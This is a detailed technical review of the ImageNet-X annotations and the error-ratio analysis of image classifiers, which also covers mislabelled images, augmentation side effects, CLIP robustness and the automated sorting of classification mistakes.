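The paper lists eleven earlier datasets built around ImageNet. For example, ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions to photographs, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because standard classifiers get them wrong. A low score on such a set shows that a network fails, but not whether pose, lighting or something else was responsible. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), who used ImageNet-X to compare four networks in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, point out that developers who know the type of mistake can collect training data to address it. A few of the eleven datasets partly explain the errors because they label other objects in the validation photographs. These labels identify cases where the network named a different object in the scene, but no other kind of error.

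A test set can also be hard for reasons that reveal little about a classifier's weaknesses, such as wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that classifiers tend to get wrong, and estimated that about 36% of them are mislabeled. The estimate is rough because it rests partly on one volunteer's answers. But the paper also found that most of the ImageNet validation photographs that pass a strict test of difficulty have wrong labels or show several objects.

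### Three prototypes and a form

It is difficult to tell from one photograph alone whether its pose or colour is unusual, so annotators saw each photograph beside three prototypical images of its class, the ones that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked any of sixteen factors that distinguished the photograph from the prototypes, then described the differences in a short text and summed up the main one in a word.

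The researchers trained the annotators and had several people review a subset of the work to check its quality. After that, each photograph had one annotator. The labels cover all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and a random 12,000 from the training set. Facebook Research, the group at Meta behind the project, released them with a small Python package. Because the photographs come from ImageNet, anyone who has tested a classifier on it can sort the classifier's mistakes by factor without collecting new images.

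The paper illustrates the form with a photograph of a cow. The annotator ticked six factors: pose, partial view, object blocking, smaller, background and colour. The annotator then described the photograph as "cow in water at the beach" and gave "beach, far-away" as the one-word summary. If a classifier gets this photograph wrong, one or more of the six differences could be the reason.

The table defines the sixteen factors and gives the number of validation photographs for each. The last column gives the number of photographs for which each factor is the top factor, meaning the one judged to be the main difference.

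| Group | Factor | How the photograph differs from the prototypes | Ticked | Top factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Pose | The object is in another pose or another part of the picture | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| | Partial view | The edge of the picture cuts the object off | 1,504 | 640 |
| Blocking | Object blocking | Another object hides part of it | 219 | 80 |
| | Person blocking | A person or body part, such as a hand, hides part of it | 105 | 60 |
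| Surroundings | Background | The background is different | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| | Multiple objects | There is at least one other prominent object | 1,837 | 41 |
| Size | Smaller | The object fills only a small part of the scene | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| | Larger | The object dominates the picture | 390 | 151 |
| Lighting | Brighter | The light is brighter | 95 | 45 |
| | Darker | The light is darker | 515 | 123 |
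| The object itself | Colour | It has a different colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| | Pattern | It has a different pattern, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| | Texture | It has a different texture, like a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| | Shape | It has a different shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| | Subcategory | It is a distinct type or breed, like a minivan among cars | 3,606 | 586 |
| Whole picture | Style | The image is in another style, such as a sketch | 574 | 44 |

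Five of the factors describe the object rather than how it was photographed. A test that rotates a rendered model of one bus cannot cover these factors, because they describe differences between buses.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked whether the list was complete enough by looking at the twenty most common one-word summaries. All of them fitted one of the sixteen factors. For example, "top-view" and "facing-left" belong to pose, and "grass" belongs to background. The list therefore covers the common differences, but this check could not have found unusual ones that it lacks.

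### Choosing the top factor

Annotators ticked pose on 80% of the validation photographs and background on 71%. Two photographs rarely have the same background, so many of these ticks record trivial differences. The researchers therefore reduced each photograph's ticks to one top factor, using the annotator's text to decide which difference mattered most.

They did this with spaCy, a software library that turns words into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that words with related meanings get similar vectors. The program compares the vector of the annotator's text with the vectors of the ticked factors and picks the closest. By default, the vector of a text is the average of its words' vectors, according to *spaCy 101*, a guide from Explosion, the company that makes the library.

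In an invented example with two numbers per word, "background" is (1, 0), "smaller" is (0, 1), "beach" is (0.9, 0.1) and "distant" is (0.2, 0.8). The text "distant beach" averages to (0.55, 0.45). Its similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, is 0.77 to "background" and 0.63 to "smaller", so background becomes the top factor. If the annotator adds the word "tiny", with vector (0.1, 0.9), to the description of the same photograph, the average moves to (0.4, 0.6) and smaller becomes the top factor, with a similarity of 0.83 against 0.55 for background.

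Real annotations can be harder to match. For a photograph of a pitcher, an annotator ticked colour, pattern and background and wrote "Antique, Victorian". Neither word clearly refers to any of the three, so the match depends on which words appeared in similar contexts in the texts used to train spaCy's vectors. Explosion, the company that develops spaCy, warns that there is no objective definition of similarity and that an averaged vector may not represent the meaning of a phrase.

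The way top factors were chosen may explain why "multiple objects" was ticked for 1,837 photographs but became the top factor for only 41. Someone describing a sea lion with a ball writes "red ball", not "multiple objects", and the average of the word vectors for "multiple" and "objects" is probably not close to "red ball". Style also remained the top factor for only 8% of its photographs, compared with 57% for person blocking. A second object may seldom be the main difference, but a 98% drop looks more like a fault of the method.

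The step also leaves pose and background about as dominant as before. Together they made up 64% of all ticks, and they make up 65% of the top factors. Pose falls from 39,862 photographs to 15,031 and background from 35,467 to 14,743, but every factor's count has to fall when each photograph keeps only one. The top factors add up to only 46,027, which leaves some 4,000 photographs without one. The paper does not explain why, although it reports that very few photographs had no ticks at all.

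The researchers repeated their main analysis of classifiers using every factor the annotators had ticked. They found broadly the same results, but some factors changed rank considerably. In the ordering of the sixteen factors from least to most associated with errors, "brighter" moved from third to tenth and "style" from tenth to fourth.

### What the labels show about ImageNet

Annotators marked only 0.2% of the validation photographs as brighter than the prototypes, 1% as darker, and well under 1% as having something in front of the object. Most of the variation they recorded was in pose, background, colour and pattern.

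How images vary also depends on their class. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes into 17 groups, such as dogs, birds and furniture. Dogs vary more than other groups in pose and background and less in colour, pattern and shape, probably because ImageNet gives many breeds their own class. The commodity group, which includes clothing and home appliances, varies more in colour and pattern and less in pose. These tendencies are weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between an image being of a dog and annotators ticking pattern is −0.17, and for pose it is 0.10.

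The most common factors come in the same order in the training and validation photographs, and the paper concludes that the two sets have similar distributions of factors. But annotators ticked pattern on 57% of the training photographs and only 31% of the validation ones, and with samples this large, chance would rarely produce a difference of even 2 points. The photographs may differ because the two sets came from different mixes of search engines. The annotators may also have worked differently. They ticked an average of 2.9 factors per training photograph and 2.4 per validation photograph, and the form for the training set had separate boxes for pose and location, which the researchers later merged. Until the cause is known, a comparison of how common a factor is in the two sets is weak evidence of what networks lacked in training.

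### Different from the prototypes, not unusual

A tick means that an image differs from the three prototype photographs of its class. If all three show a bus from the left, a bus seen from the right gets a tick for pose, and so does a bus on its roof. A bus that is merely off-centre can get one too. Annotators ticked pose for four fifths of ImageNet's images, but a person would not find most of these poses strange, and most of the differences are much milder than the rotations that Alcorn and colleagues rendered.

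The choice of prototypes also depends on one network. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues defend it by noting that 115 more accurate networks classified 99.4% of the prototypes correctly on average, and infer that good networks agree on them. This shows that the prototypes are easy for all of these networks, but not that using another network would have produced the same three, and with different prototypes the annotators would have ticked different boxes. With only three prototypes, whether a black cow counts as having a different colour also depends on whether one of them happened to show a black cow.

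A class can also have too few suitable prototypes for this method. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, but used hand-picked prototypes for classes in which the network did not classify enough pictures correctly.

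A photograph without a tick for multiple objects cannot be assumed to show only one. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the photographs. The earlier *From ImageNet to Image Classification* had put the share at over a fifth. In ImageNet-X, only 3.7% have the tick. The definitions differ, since ImageNet-X requires the other object to be prominent. Annotators also had no reason to tick the box if the prototypes were just as crowded.

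### Labels, annotators and small samples

Volkov and colleagues also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. One photograph labelled as a pier shows a suspension bridge. An annotator comparing it with three piers will probably tick shape or subcategory, and a classifier's correct answer of "suspension bridge" then counts as an error associated with that factor. Dollar Street annotators were asked whether they agreed with the class label, and they disputed 18.1% of the labels. The ImageNet-X form in the paper has no such question.

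The paper also does not report how often two annotators agreed. Annotators could disagree about judgements such as "different texture", but with only one annotator per photograph, such disagreements would not be visible. Work by Volkov and colleagues suggests that training annotators is not enough by itself. On a set of difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that annotation at this scale needs repeated rounds of correction.

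Sample size limits what anyone can learn about the rare factors. The main measure in ImageNet-X is the error ratio, a model's error rate on images with a given factor divided by its error rate on all images. Take a network that is wrong on 24% of all photographs, as ResNet-50 is, and suppose that a second object makes no difference to it, so that the true ratio is 1. On 41 photographs, the standard error of its error rate is

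√(0.24 × 0.76 / 41) ≈ 0.067

which is 28% of 0.24. The measured ratio could easily fall anywhere from 0.45 to 1.55. For pose, with 15,031 photographs, the same calculation gives a range of about 0.97 to 1.03. Splitting the rare factors further by type of object leaves only a handful of photographs in each group.

### Factors that occur together

Even a precise error ratio measures only an association. The colour and pattern labels have a correlation of 0.21, and Gustafson and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, 0.19, on Dollar Street. The labels "larger" and "partial view" have a correlation of 0.18, since an object photographed from close up often extends past the edge of the picture.

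A factor can have a high error ratio without causing errors if it often occurs alongside one that does. Suppose a network is wrong on 20% of photographs overall but on 50% of those where the frame cuts the object off, and that the object's size has no effect. If 60% of the photographs marked "larger" are also cut off, the network will be wrong on 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38% of them, which gives "larger" an error ratio of 1.9. Choosing a top factor does not solve this, because the object is still cut off whichever factor the program picks. Separating the two effects would require pictures in which only the size changes, like those Ibrahim and colleagues rendered, or at least a comparison of large objects that are cut off with large objects that are not.

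## What ImageNet-X showed about 2,200 models

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the ImageNet-X labels to sort the mistakes of 2,200 trained networks and found that very different kinds of network had much the same weaknesses. The networks did worst when the object had an unusual texture or shape, was an unusual type within its class, or had something in front of or beside it. They did best when the main difference was pose, pattern or brighter light, and about as well as usual when it was background or colour.

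### The error ratio

Written as a formula, the error ratio is

error ratio = P(wrong | factor) / P(wrong)

P(wrong) is a model's error rate on all 50,000 validation photographs, and P(wrong | factor) is its error rate on the photographs with a given factor. A ratio of 1 means that the model fails on these photographs as often as it does overall. By Bayes' rule,

P(wrong | factor) = P(factor | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(factor)

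Dividing both sides by P(wrong) gives a second form:

error ratio = P(factor | wrong) / P(factor)

The same number therefore measures how much more common a factor is among the model's mistakes than in the whole collection.

One vision transformer in the study was 84% accurate and had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory. The model was wrong on 16% of all photographs. If its ratio for texture was 2.07, the middle of that range, it would be wrong on 2.07 × 16%, or about 33%, of the 283 photographs with an unusual texture, which is about 94 mistakes. The second form of the ratio gives the same answer. Texture photographs are 0.566% of the collection but would account for 94 of the model's 8,000 mistakes, or 1.17%, and 1.17 / 0.566 is 2.07.

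A factor with a high ratio can still account for few mistakes. Pose is the top factor for 30% of the photographs. With a ratio of 0.8, roughly what the paper reports for ResNet-50, those photographs would make up 24% of all mistakes, about twenty times the share for texture.

The ratio is also imprecise for the rarest factors. For a model with 84% accuracy and a true ratio of 1, the ratio measured on the 45 "brighter" photographs has a standard error of about 0.34, so it could easily fall between 0.3 and 1.7. Testing more models does not solve this, because all 2,200 were tested on the same 45 photographs. If those photographs are easy for some other reason, every model will seem to handle bright light well.

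Comparing ratios between models also requires care, because the more accurate a model is, the higher its ratio can be. The maximum is 1 / P(wrong), reached when the model gets every photograph with the factor wrong. Suppose a small model is wrong on 30% of all photographs and 60% of texture ones, and a larger model on 15% and 45%. The larger model makes fewer mistakes both overall and on texture photographs, but its ratio is 3 instead of 2. Something similar may have happened with EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks whose ratios grew with the size of the network.

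### What the models had in common

The 2,200 models included many from a public collection of ImageNet classifiers and self-supervised networks such as DINO and SimCLR. For 209 models, most of them convolutional, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues plotted accuracy on each factor against overall accuracy. Models with similar overall accuracy had similar accuracy on each factor. Most struggled with subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape, even as overall accuracy rose. The best models were nearly as accurate on person blocking and style as they were overall.

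Some of this consistency follows from arithmetic. Pose or background is the top factor in 60% of the validation photographs, so a model's overall accuracy is largely its accuracy on those two factors. The paper also points out that a model with 100% overall accuracy must have 100% on every factor. The rare factors provide better evidence because they barely affect the overall score, so a model's accuracy on them could in principle be much higher or lower than its overall accuracy.

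The researchers also compared error ratios across four groups of models: those trained with labels on ImageNet alone, those trained with labels on more data, self-supervised models, and models trained with methods meant to improve robustness. The groups had similar ratios. Self-supervised models did slightly better on seven factors, including texture, subcategory and object blocking, and models trained on more data did better on person blocking.

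Texture, subcategory, object blocking, person blocking, multiple objects and shape had the highest ratios whether the researchers counted every ticked factor or only one per photograph. This agreement matters most for multiple objects, because counting every ticked factor includes many more photographs with that factor, which reduces the standard error for a ratio near 1 to about 0.05.

The strengths do not hold for every model. In the ResNet-50 networks that the researchers trained themselves, the ratio was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for pose in most runs, but slightly above 1 for background and colour. These networks therefore failed slightly more often than usual on photographs with an unusual background. The paper lists "darker" as a strength of the 209 models, but as a weakness of both ResNet-50 and the vision transformer.

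Changing the pose can still reduce accuracy even when the ratio for pose is below 1. The ratio compares photographs with a changed pose to all the others, nearly all of which differ from the prototypes in some other way. The rendered tests by Ibrahim and colleagues compared changed poses with canonical ones and found large drops in accuracy.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also checked whether the ratios predict results on other test sets. Across models, the texture ratio had a correlation of 0.98 with the result on ObjectNet and 0.96 with that on ImageNet-A. Other ratios correlated almost as strongly with the ObjectNet result, with subcategory at 0.97 and shape at 0.96. The method may inflate these correlations. According to the paper's text, the results on the other test sets were also error ratios. If both ratios have the model's overall ImageNet error rate as their denominator, a low rate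 raises both, so they can be correlated even when the errors on the two sets of photographs are not.

### A vision transformer and its relatives

The vision transformer and ResNet-50 had similar profiles, with high ratios for texture, both kinds of blocking, subcategory, darker light and multiple objects. For texture, the ratio was about 2.1 for the transformer and 2.5 for ResNet-50. The difference in error rates was larger because ResNet-50 also makes more mistakes overall. It was wrong on about 60% of the texture photographs, and the transformer was wrong on about 34%.

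DINO, a self-supervised transformer, had nearly the same ratios as the supervised transformer. For convolutional networks, self-supervision seemed to matter more. The ratio for multiple objects was 2.03 for ResNet-50 but 1.22 for SimCLR, a self-supervised network of the same type. But with only 41 photographs, the standard error of ResNet-50's ratio is about 0.3. The researchers think the differences between these two networks probably come from SimCLR's colour augmentation.

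The paper also breaks the ratios down by class group. The table shows the three groups on which the vision transformer was least accurate, plus the dog group.

| Group | Accuracy | Factors with the highest error ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | 67.2% | Object blocking 2.9, texture 1.8, larger 1.7 |
| Snake | 72.4% | Object blocking 3.4, person blocking 3.4, darker 3.4 |
| Commodity | 73.0% | Style 3.5, darker 2.1, larger 1.8, texture 1.8 |
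| Dog | 75.7% | Person blocking 3.9, multiple objects 3.9, subcategory 3.4 |

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that a model's weaknesses vary by type of object. This is plausible, but many of the ratios must come from only a few photographs. Object blocking is the top factor for 80 photographs, fewer than five per group on average. With an accuracy of 72.4%, the ratio for snakes can't exceed about 3.6, so the three values of 3.4 probably mean that the model got every photograph with those factors wrong, which can easily happen when there are only one or two. For birds, object blocking has a ratio of 0 for the vision transformer and 12.9 for DINO, a difference that a single photograph could produce.

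A few patterns appear in all four models the paper examines this way (the vision transformer, DINO, ResNet-50 and SimCLR). The subcategory ratio for dogs is between 2.7 and 4.2. Most breeds have their own class, so a dog that looks like a different type from the prototypes may belong to another breed and have the wrong label. The pose ratio is between 0.7 and 0.9 for dogs and about 0.5 for food.

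### More data, robustness methods and CLIP

Models trained on larger datasets were more accurate on every factor, but their error ratios stayed similar, so the most common kinds of mistake changed little. Methods designed to improve robustness made no significant difference to accuracy on individual factors. These included CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another; AdvProp, which adds images altered to mislead the network; and AutoAugment, which searches for a good combination of image alterations.

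In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) found a similar regularity using a different way of sorting errors. They used a program to classify the errors of more than 900 models. A model's top-1 accuracy strongly predicted what share of its errors belonged to each type, whatever its architecture, size or training data. As models improved, severe errors made up a smaller share of their mistakes.

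CLIP models are a partial exception. Vishniakov and colleagues calculated error ratios for a supervised vision transformer, a supervised ConvNeXt (a convolutional network), and CLIP versions of both. All four models had their highest ratio for texture, and the two architectures had similar ratios for most factors. The CLIP models had lower ratios than the supervised ones, especially for shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darker lighting.

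The researchers call this a significant advantage for CLIP and think its more varied training data is the likely reason. They also warn that the ratios are hard to compare because the CLIP networks were about 18 points less accurate overall. The CLIP transformer was wrong on 33% of all photographs, so its ratio could not exceed 3, while the limit for the supervised transformer was almost 7. For example, if the CLIP transformer had a ratio of 1.5 for some factor, it would be wrong on about half of the photographs with that factor, while a supervised transformer with a ratio of 2.5 would be wrong on 36%.

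Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) avoided this problem in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. For each of the ten factors with enough photographs, they plotted each model's accuracy on that factor against its overall accuracy and fitted a line. A model above the line is more accurate on the factor than its overall accuracy would predict. They tested 84 CLIP models without further training, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers.

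CLIP models without fine-tuning did better than expected on the factors subcategory, smaller, colour, shape, texture and larger. They did worse on pose and partial view, and about the same as other models on background. Models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, did better on shape, while those trained on WIT, the collection behind the original CLIP, did better on background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so more images from one source apparently improved the models without changing their particular strengths.

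Even so, every model was less accurate on smaller objects, and on objects with an unusual shape or texture, than it was overall. Tu and colleagues attribute this to training data and objectives rather than architecture. Their study supports the claim that models share certain weaknesses, but also shows that training on different data changes the severity of those weaknesses.

The 2,200 models date from 2022 or earlier, and these later studies mainly add CLIP models from the next few years. No published study seems to have repeated the analysis on the leading networks of 2025 and 2026, such as DINOv3 or PEcore, so their error ratios are unknown.

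### When the label is wrong

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether wrong labels could explain the weaknesses the models shared. They scored the original labels, as if they were a model's answers, against ReaL, a 2020 relabelling of the validation set that can give a photograph several correct classes. The original labels were least accurate on the same factors as the models, which the researchers call a potential explanation for the models' weaknesses.

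*Hard or Mislabeled?* shows how much wrong labels contribute to failures that models share. It tested 66 supervised classifiers and found 1,892 validation photographs that all of them misclassified. According to Volkov and colleagues' relabelling, 61% of these photographs have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% have a correct label and show a single labelled object.

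The failures common to every model are therefore mostly problems with the test, but they are a small part of any one model's mistakes. ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation set, and only 28% of those photographs have a wrong label. The paper does not break down its results by ImageNet-X factor, so the share of wrong labels among the texture photographs, for example, could be higher or lower.

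A rough calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how far wrong labels could raise a ratio. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that a typical classifier disagrees with about 53% of wrong labels. It matches the rest, probably because it trained on photographs with the same kinds of labelling error. Suppose a model is also wrong on 10% of correctly labelled photographs, whatever the factor. With 11% of labels wrong, its overall error rate is

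0.11 × 53% + 0.89 × 10% ≈ 15%

If 25% of the texture photographs had wrong labels, the model would be wrong on about 21% of all texture photographs, for a ratio of 1.4. A ratio of 2 would require wrong labels on about 45% of them. Wrong labels can make a factor look harder than it is, but they would have to be very common to explain the highest ratios on their own.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also scored the models against ReaL. Their plots appear to rank the factors from hardest to easiest, and with the new labels the top three are texture, subcategory and shape. Object blocking drops from third to twelfth, and multiple objects from fourth to eighth. This makes sense if models often predict the class of the object in front, which can be correct under ReaL but is wrong under the original label. The comparison uses few photographs, but it suggests that the weakness with texture, subcategory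 and shape is real, while much of the apparent weakness with crowded scenes comes from allowing only one answer. ReaL also has errors. Its raters judged only classes that a set of models had proposed, so its labels can miss an object that none of those models identified.

### Cropping, colour changes and blur

The comparison of 2,200 models cannot separate the effect of a training method from everything else that differed between them. To isolate data augmentation, the researchers trained ResNet-50 many times with the same settings and the same order of photographs, changing only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed. Every run also used mirror images. They tested three augmentations:

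- Random cropping trains the network on enlarged pieces of each photograph. The smallest allowed piece ranged from the whole picture (no cropping) down to 8% of its area, which is the usual setting.
- Colour jitter changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random. At full strength, it also turned half of the pictures grey and partly inverted the tones of 30%.
- Gaussian blur smooths each picture, at full strength more heavily than is usual even in self-supervised training.

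Each augmentation lowered the error ratio for some factors and raised it for others. The paper's main text and plot caption list different effects, so the table separates those that appear in both.

| Augmentation | In both text and caption | In the text only | In the caption only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Better on pose and partial view | Better on pattern, worse on subcategory | Worse on smaller objects |
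| Colour jitter | Better on colour and on darker or brighter light | Worse on pose | Better on larger objects |
| Blur | Better on subcategory, worse on pose | Better on texture | Better on colour |

The caption contradicts itself on cropping's effect on background, listing it first as a loss and then as a gain. The plots further support two of the side effects in the table, including them among the statistically significant results. The conference paper's abstract gives colour jitter's effect on pose as its example of a side effect, while the abstract posted online in 2022 gives cropping's effect on smaller objects.

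Some of the effects are easy to explain. A cropped training picture often shows only part of an object, off-centre, which trains the network on partial views and on the changes of position that ImageNet-X counts as pose. Enlarging a crop with 8% of the picture's area to full size also makes objects about 3.5 times as wide, so the network may train on fewer small ones. A small crop can also miss a small object entirely, leaving only background under the object's label. There is no obvious reason for colour jitter to affect pose, and the researchers call that result surprising.

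In the plots, 18 of the 48 combinations of augmentation and factor show a significant effect. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only two or three, so most of the changes in ratio are probably real. But some are very small. Colour jitter, for example, moved the pose ratio only between about 0.78 and 0.82. For a network that is wrong on 24% of all photographs, a rise of 0.04 means about one extra mistake per hundred pose photographs. Pose remained one of the network's strengths at every level of colour jitter.

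A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that cropping usually raises average accuracy considerably. For example, if cropping lowers a network's overall error rate from 30% to 24% but raises its subcategory ratio from 1.8 to 2.0, the error rate on subcategory photographs falls from 54% to 48%. The network is now less robust to differences in subcategory as measured by the ratio, but it classifies more of those photographs correctly.

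The blur results could instead mean that heavy blur made the network bad at everything. As blur increased, high ratios such as those for texture and subcategory fell towards 1, and the low ratio for pose rose towards 1, as would then be expected. A network that is wrong on 80% of photographs cannot have a ratio above 1.25 for any factor. The plots show only ratios, so readers cannot tell from them whether the network got better at handling texture or worse at everything.

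Studies that measure accuracy directly confirm that augmentation can lower it for some classes. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared networks trained with random crops and with a fixed central crop, with five runs of each. On average, random cropping lowered accuracy on 12.3% of classes. Some of those drops must be chance, since each class has only 50 validation photographs. But 17 classes did worse with random cropping in more than 70% of the 25 comparisons between runs. Accuracy fell by 22 points on cassette players and by 21 on maillots, a kind of swimsuit. The researchers found no pattern among the classes that did worse.

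CLIP's weakness on pose might also be a side effect of augmentation. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) suggested this in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, an earlier version of their study, but did not test it. CLIP did worse than expected on pose and partial view, the two factors on which cropping improved ResNet-50, so light cropping during CLIP's training is one possible cause.

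### Data or architecture

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and studying augmentation more closely, with less emphasis on architecture and on the choice between supervised and self-supervised training. The evidence for focusing on data is good. Models trained on larger collections were more accurate on every factor, and Tu and colleagues found that the source of the images changes which factors CLIP handles well. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that data mattered more than architecture when they varied one factor at a time.

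The advice about architecture goes further than the evidence. The models were nearly all convolutional networks or transformers from before 2023, so their similarity is weak evidence of what a different design could do. They also differed in some ways, with transformers having lower ratios than ResNets for partial view, darker light and multiple objects. The ImageNet-X paper suggests that the result for multiple objects may arise because ResNets average features across the whole picture before classifying it. Deeper ResNets did better on most factors but considerably worse on object blocking.

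Tu and colleagues found a larger difference between architectures when models had to match points on an object between two views. CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder did better than those with a transformer, especially when the viewpoint changed a lot. But DINOv2, a transformer trained differently, did best, so the effect of an architecture can depend on how the model is trained.

The ratios are also a poor guide to which data to collect. If new training photographs lowered the vision transformer's texture ratio from 2.07 to 1, its mistakes on the 283 texture photographs would fall from 94 to about 45, but its accuracy on ImageNet would rise by only 0.1 points. The same improvement would matter far more to someone who needs to recognise shorn sheep. The importance of a weakness depends on how often the factor occurs where the model will be used, and ImageNet-X measures how often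 it occurs only in ImageNet.

Tu and colleagues propose a way to check a training collection for gaps before using it. They use a trained network to compute the average features of the ImageNet-X photographs with each factor, then assign each image in the collection to the factor with the closest average. Counting the images per factor gives an estimate of what the collection covers. For pose, however, the average would combine thousands of photographs of very different objects, so an image could be close to it because of what it shows rather than the object's pose.

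## Sorting mistakes by cause, by hand and by program

ImageNet-X starts with a fixed list of factors and counts how often each one goes with an error. Researchers can also start with the errors and ask what went wrong in each case. When one team did this for a leading classifier, 44% of its apparent mistakes were acceptable answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels.

### Correct answers that count as errors

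Unlike top-1 accuracy, multi-label accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches any ImageNet class in the photograph, but someone first has to list the valid labels. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues did this for 20,000 validation photographs by collecting predictions from about 70 classifiers and having experts judge them.

Estimates of how many labels are simply wrong vary. Peychev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues that put the share at 5.8% of the validation set, about half the 12% estimated by Volkov and colleagues. Crowd workers in the 2021 study checked only the photographs that a program had flagged as suspicious, so the study would have missed any other wrong labels.

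Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a vision transformer with three billion parameters. Its top-1 accuracy was 89.5%, and its multi-label accuracy on the 20,000 photographs was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of these, the model gave an answer that no earlier classifier had given, so nobody had judged whether it was correct. A panel of five voted on each of these answers and discussed any disagreements. In one case, the model labelled a yellow car "taxi", though the car had no other obvious sign of being one. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and accepted the answer.

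After a second round, the panel had removed 298 of the 676 mistakes, which raised multi-label accuracy to 97.9%. The panel also reviewed Greedy Soups, a more accurate classifier, and found that 46% of its new answers were correct or had a problematic label, which brought its final score to 98.6%. The best person in Shankar and colleagues' tests scored 97.4%, lower than either classifier, but was still slightly ahead on objects, as opposed to animals and plants.

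A review like this can only raise a classifier's score, because the panel checked only the answers that differed from the accepted labels. An answer that matches a wrong label still counts as correct.

### What kinds of mistake remain

The panel sorted the other 378 mistakes into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The classifier confused two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0% |
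| Fine-grained, outside ImageNet | The object has no ImageNet class, and the classifier named a similar one | A chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | The surroundings suggested an object that was not there | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | An unusual member of a class looked like something else | A stove called a hamper | 7.9% |

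They rated 41% of the mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knows the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. One major mistake was labeling pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two breeds of large white dog, the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, was a minor mistake. Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, so collecting more photographs of a few difficult classes would not remove many errors.

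The panel's categories mostly describe the wrong answer, and none of them covers pose or lighting. If a classifier calls an overturned wall clock a sundial, the panel's scheme counts the mistake as a confusion between similar classes, even if the clock would have been easy to recognise upright. ImageNet-X describes the photograph instead.

Vasudevan and colleagues also made a small test set, ImageNet-M, from the transformer's 155 major mistakes. They tried the same photographs on three other classifiers with different training and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four classifiers made a major mistake. They believe a future classifier could get all 68 right.

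The four classifiers scored 0, 9, 19 and 24 out of 68. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet, scored between 10 and 25. The three-billion-parameter transformer scored zero because the researchers chose the photographs from its failures, so the scores don't show that AlexNet is better. A fine-tuned version of CoCa, a vision-language model, got 42 right. With so few photographs, the standard error of that score is about 4, and the researchers advise looking at the individual mistakes instead of using the set to rank classifiers.

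### Automating the panel

Reviewing mistakes this way takes experts a long time, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program to do it. It applies these checks in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. **Overlapping classes.** The program accepts an answer that means the same as the label or includes it, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. **Several objects.** It accepts the name of any other object on the photograph's list of valid labels.
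3. **Similar classes.** The researchers made 161 groups of classes that an untrained person could confuse. A mix-up within a group is a fine-grained error.
4. **Objects outside ImageNet.** The program uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training photographs. If any of them is in the same group as the classifier's answer, CLIP chooses the best name for the object from a list that includes names outside ImageNet. If it chooses one of those, the error goes here.
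5. **Unusual examples.** The program looks the photograph up in the panel's list of non-prototypical ones.
6. **Spurious correlation.** The wrong answer and a valid label form one of 1,019 pairs of classes that repeatedly appear together in other photographs.
7. **Unexplained failure.** Everything else counts as severe.

Each mistake is therefore assigned the least serious cause that can explain it. Across 962 classifiers, missing labels accounted for up to 60% of top-1 errors. Among the errors that remained under multi-label scoring, confusions between similar classes accounted for up to 88% for living things and up to 50% for man-made objects. Spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the best classifiers' errors on man-made objects. For man-made objects, the share of unexplained failures fell as top-1 accuracy rose, about three times as fast above 80% accuracy as below it. Among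 classifiers with the same multi-label accuracy, those trained on more images tended to have fewer unexplained failures.

The program could explain 316 of the 378 mistakes that the panel had sorted, and it chose the panel's category for 73% of them. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because both put most mistakes in the fine-grained category. Based on the paper's counts, two sorters who assigned categories at random in the same proportions would agree on about 52%.

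The panel attributed 52 mistakes to spurious correlations, but the program put only 7 of those in the same category. One likely reason is that the program looks for pairs of classes that appear together. If a classifier labels a cow on sand as a camel because of the sand, the program would miss the spurious correlation, since cows and camels seldom appear in the same photograph. The program's counts are therefore a poor measure of how often classifiers use shortcuts.

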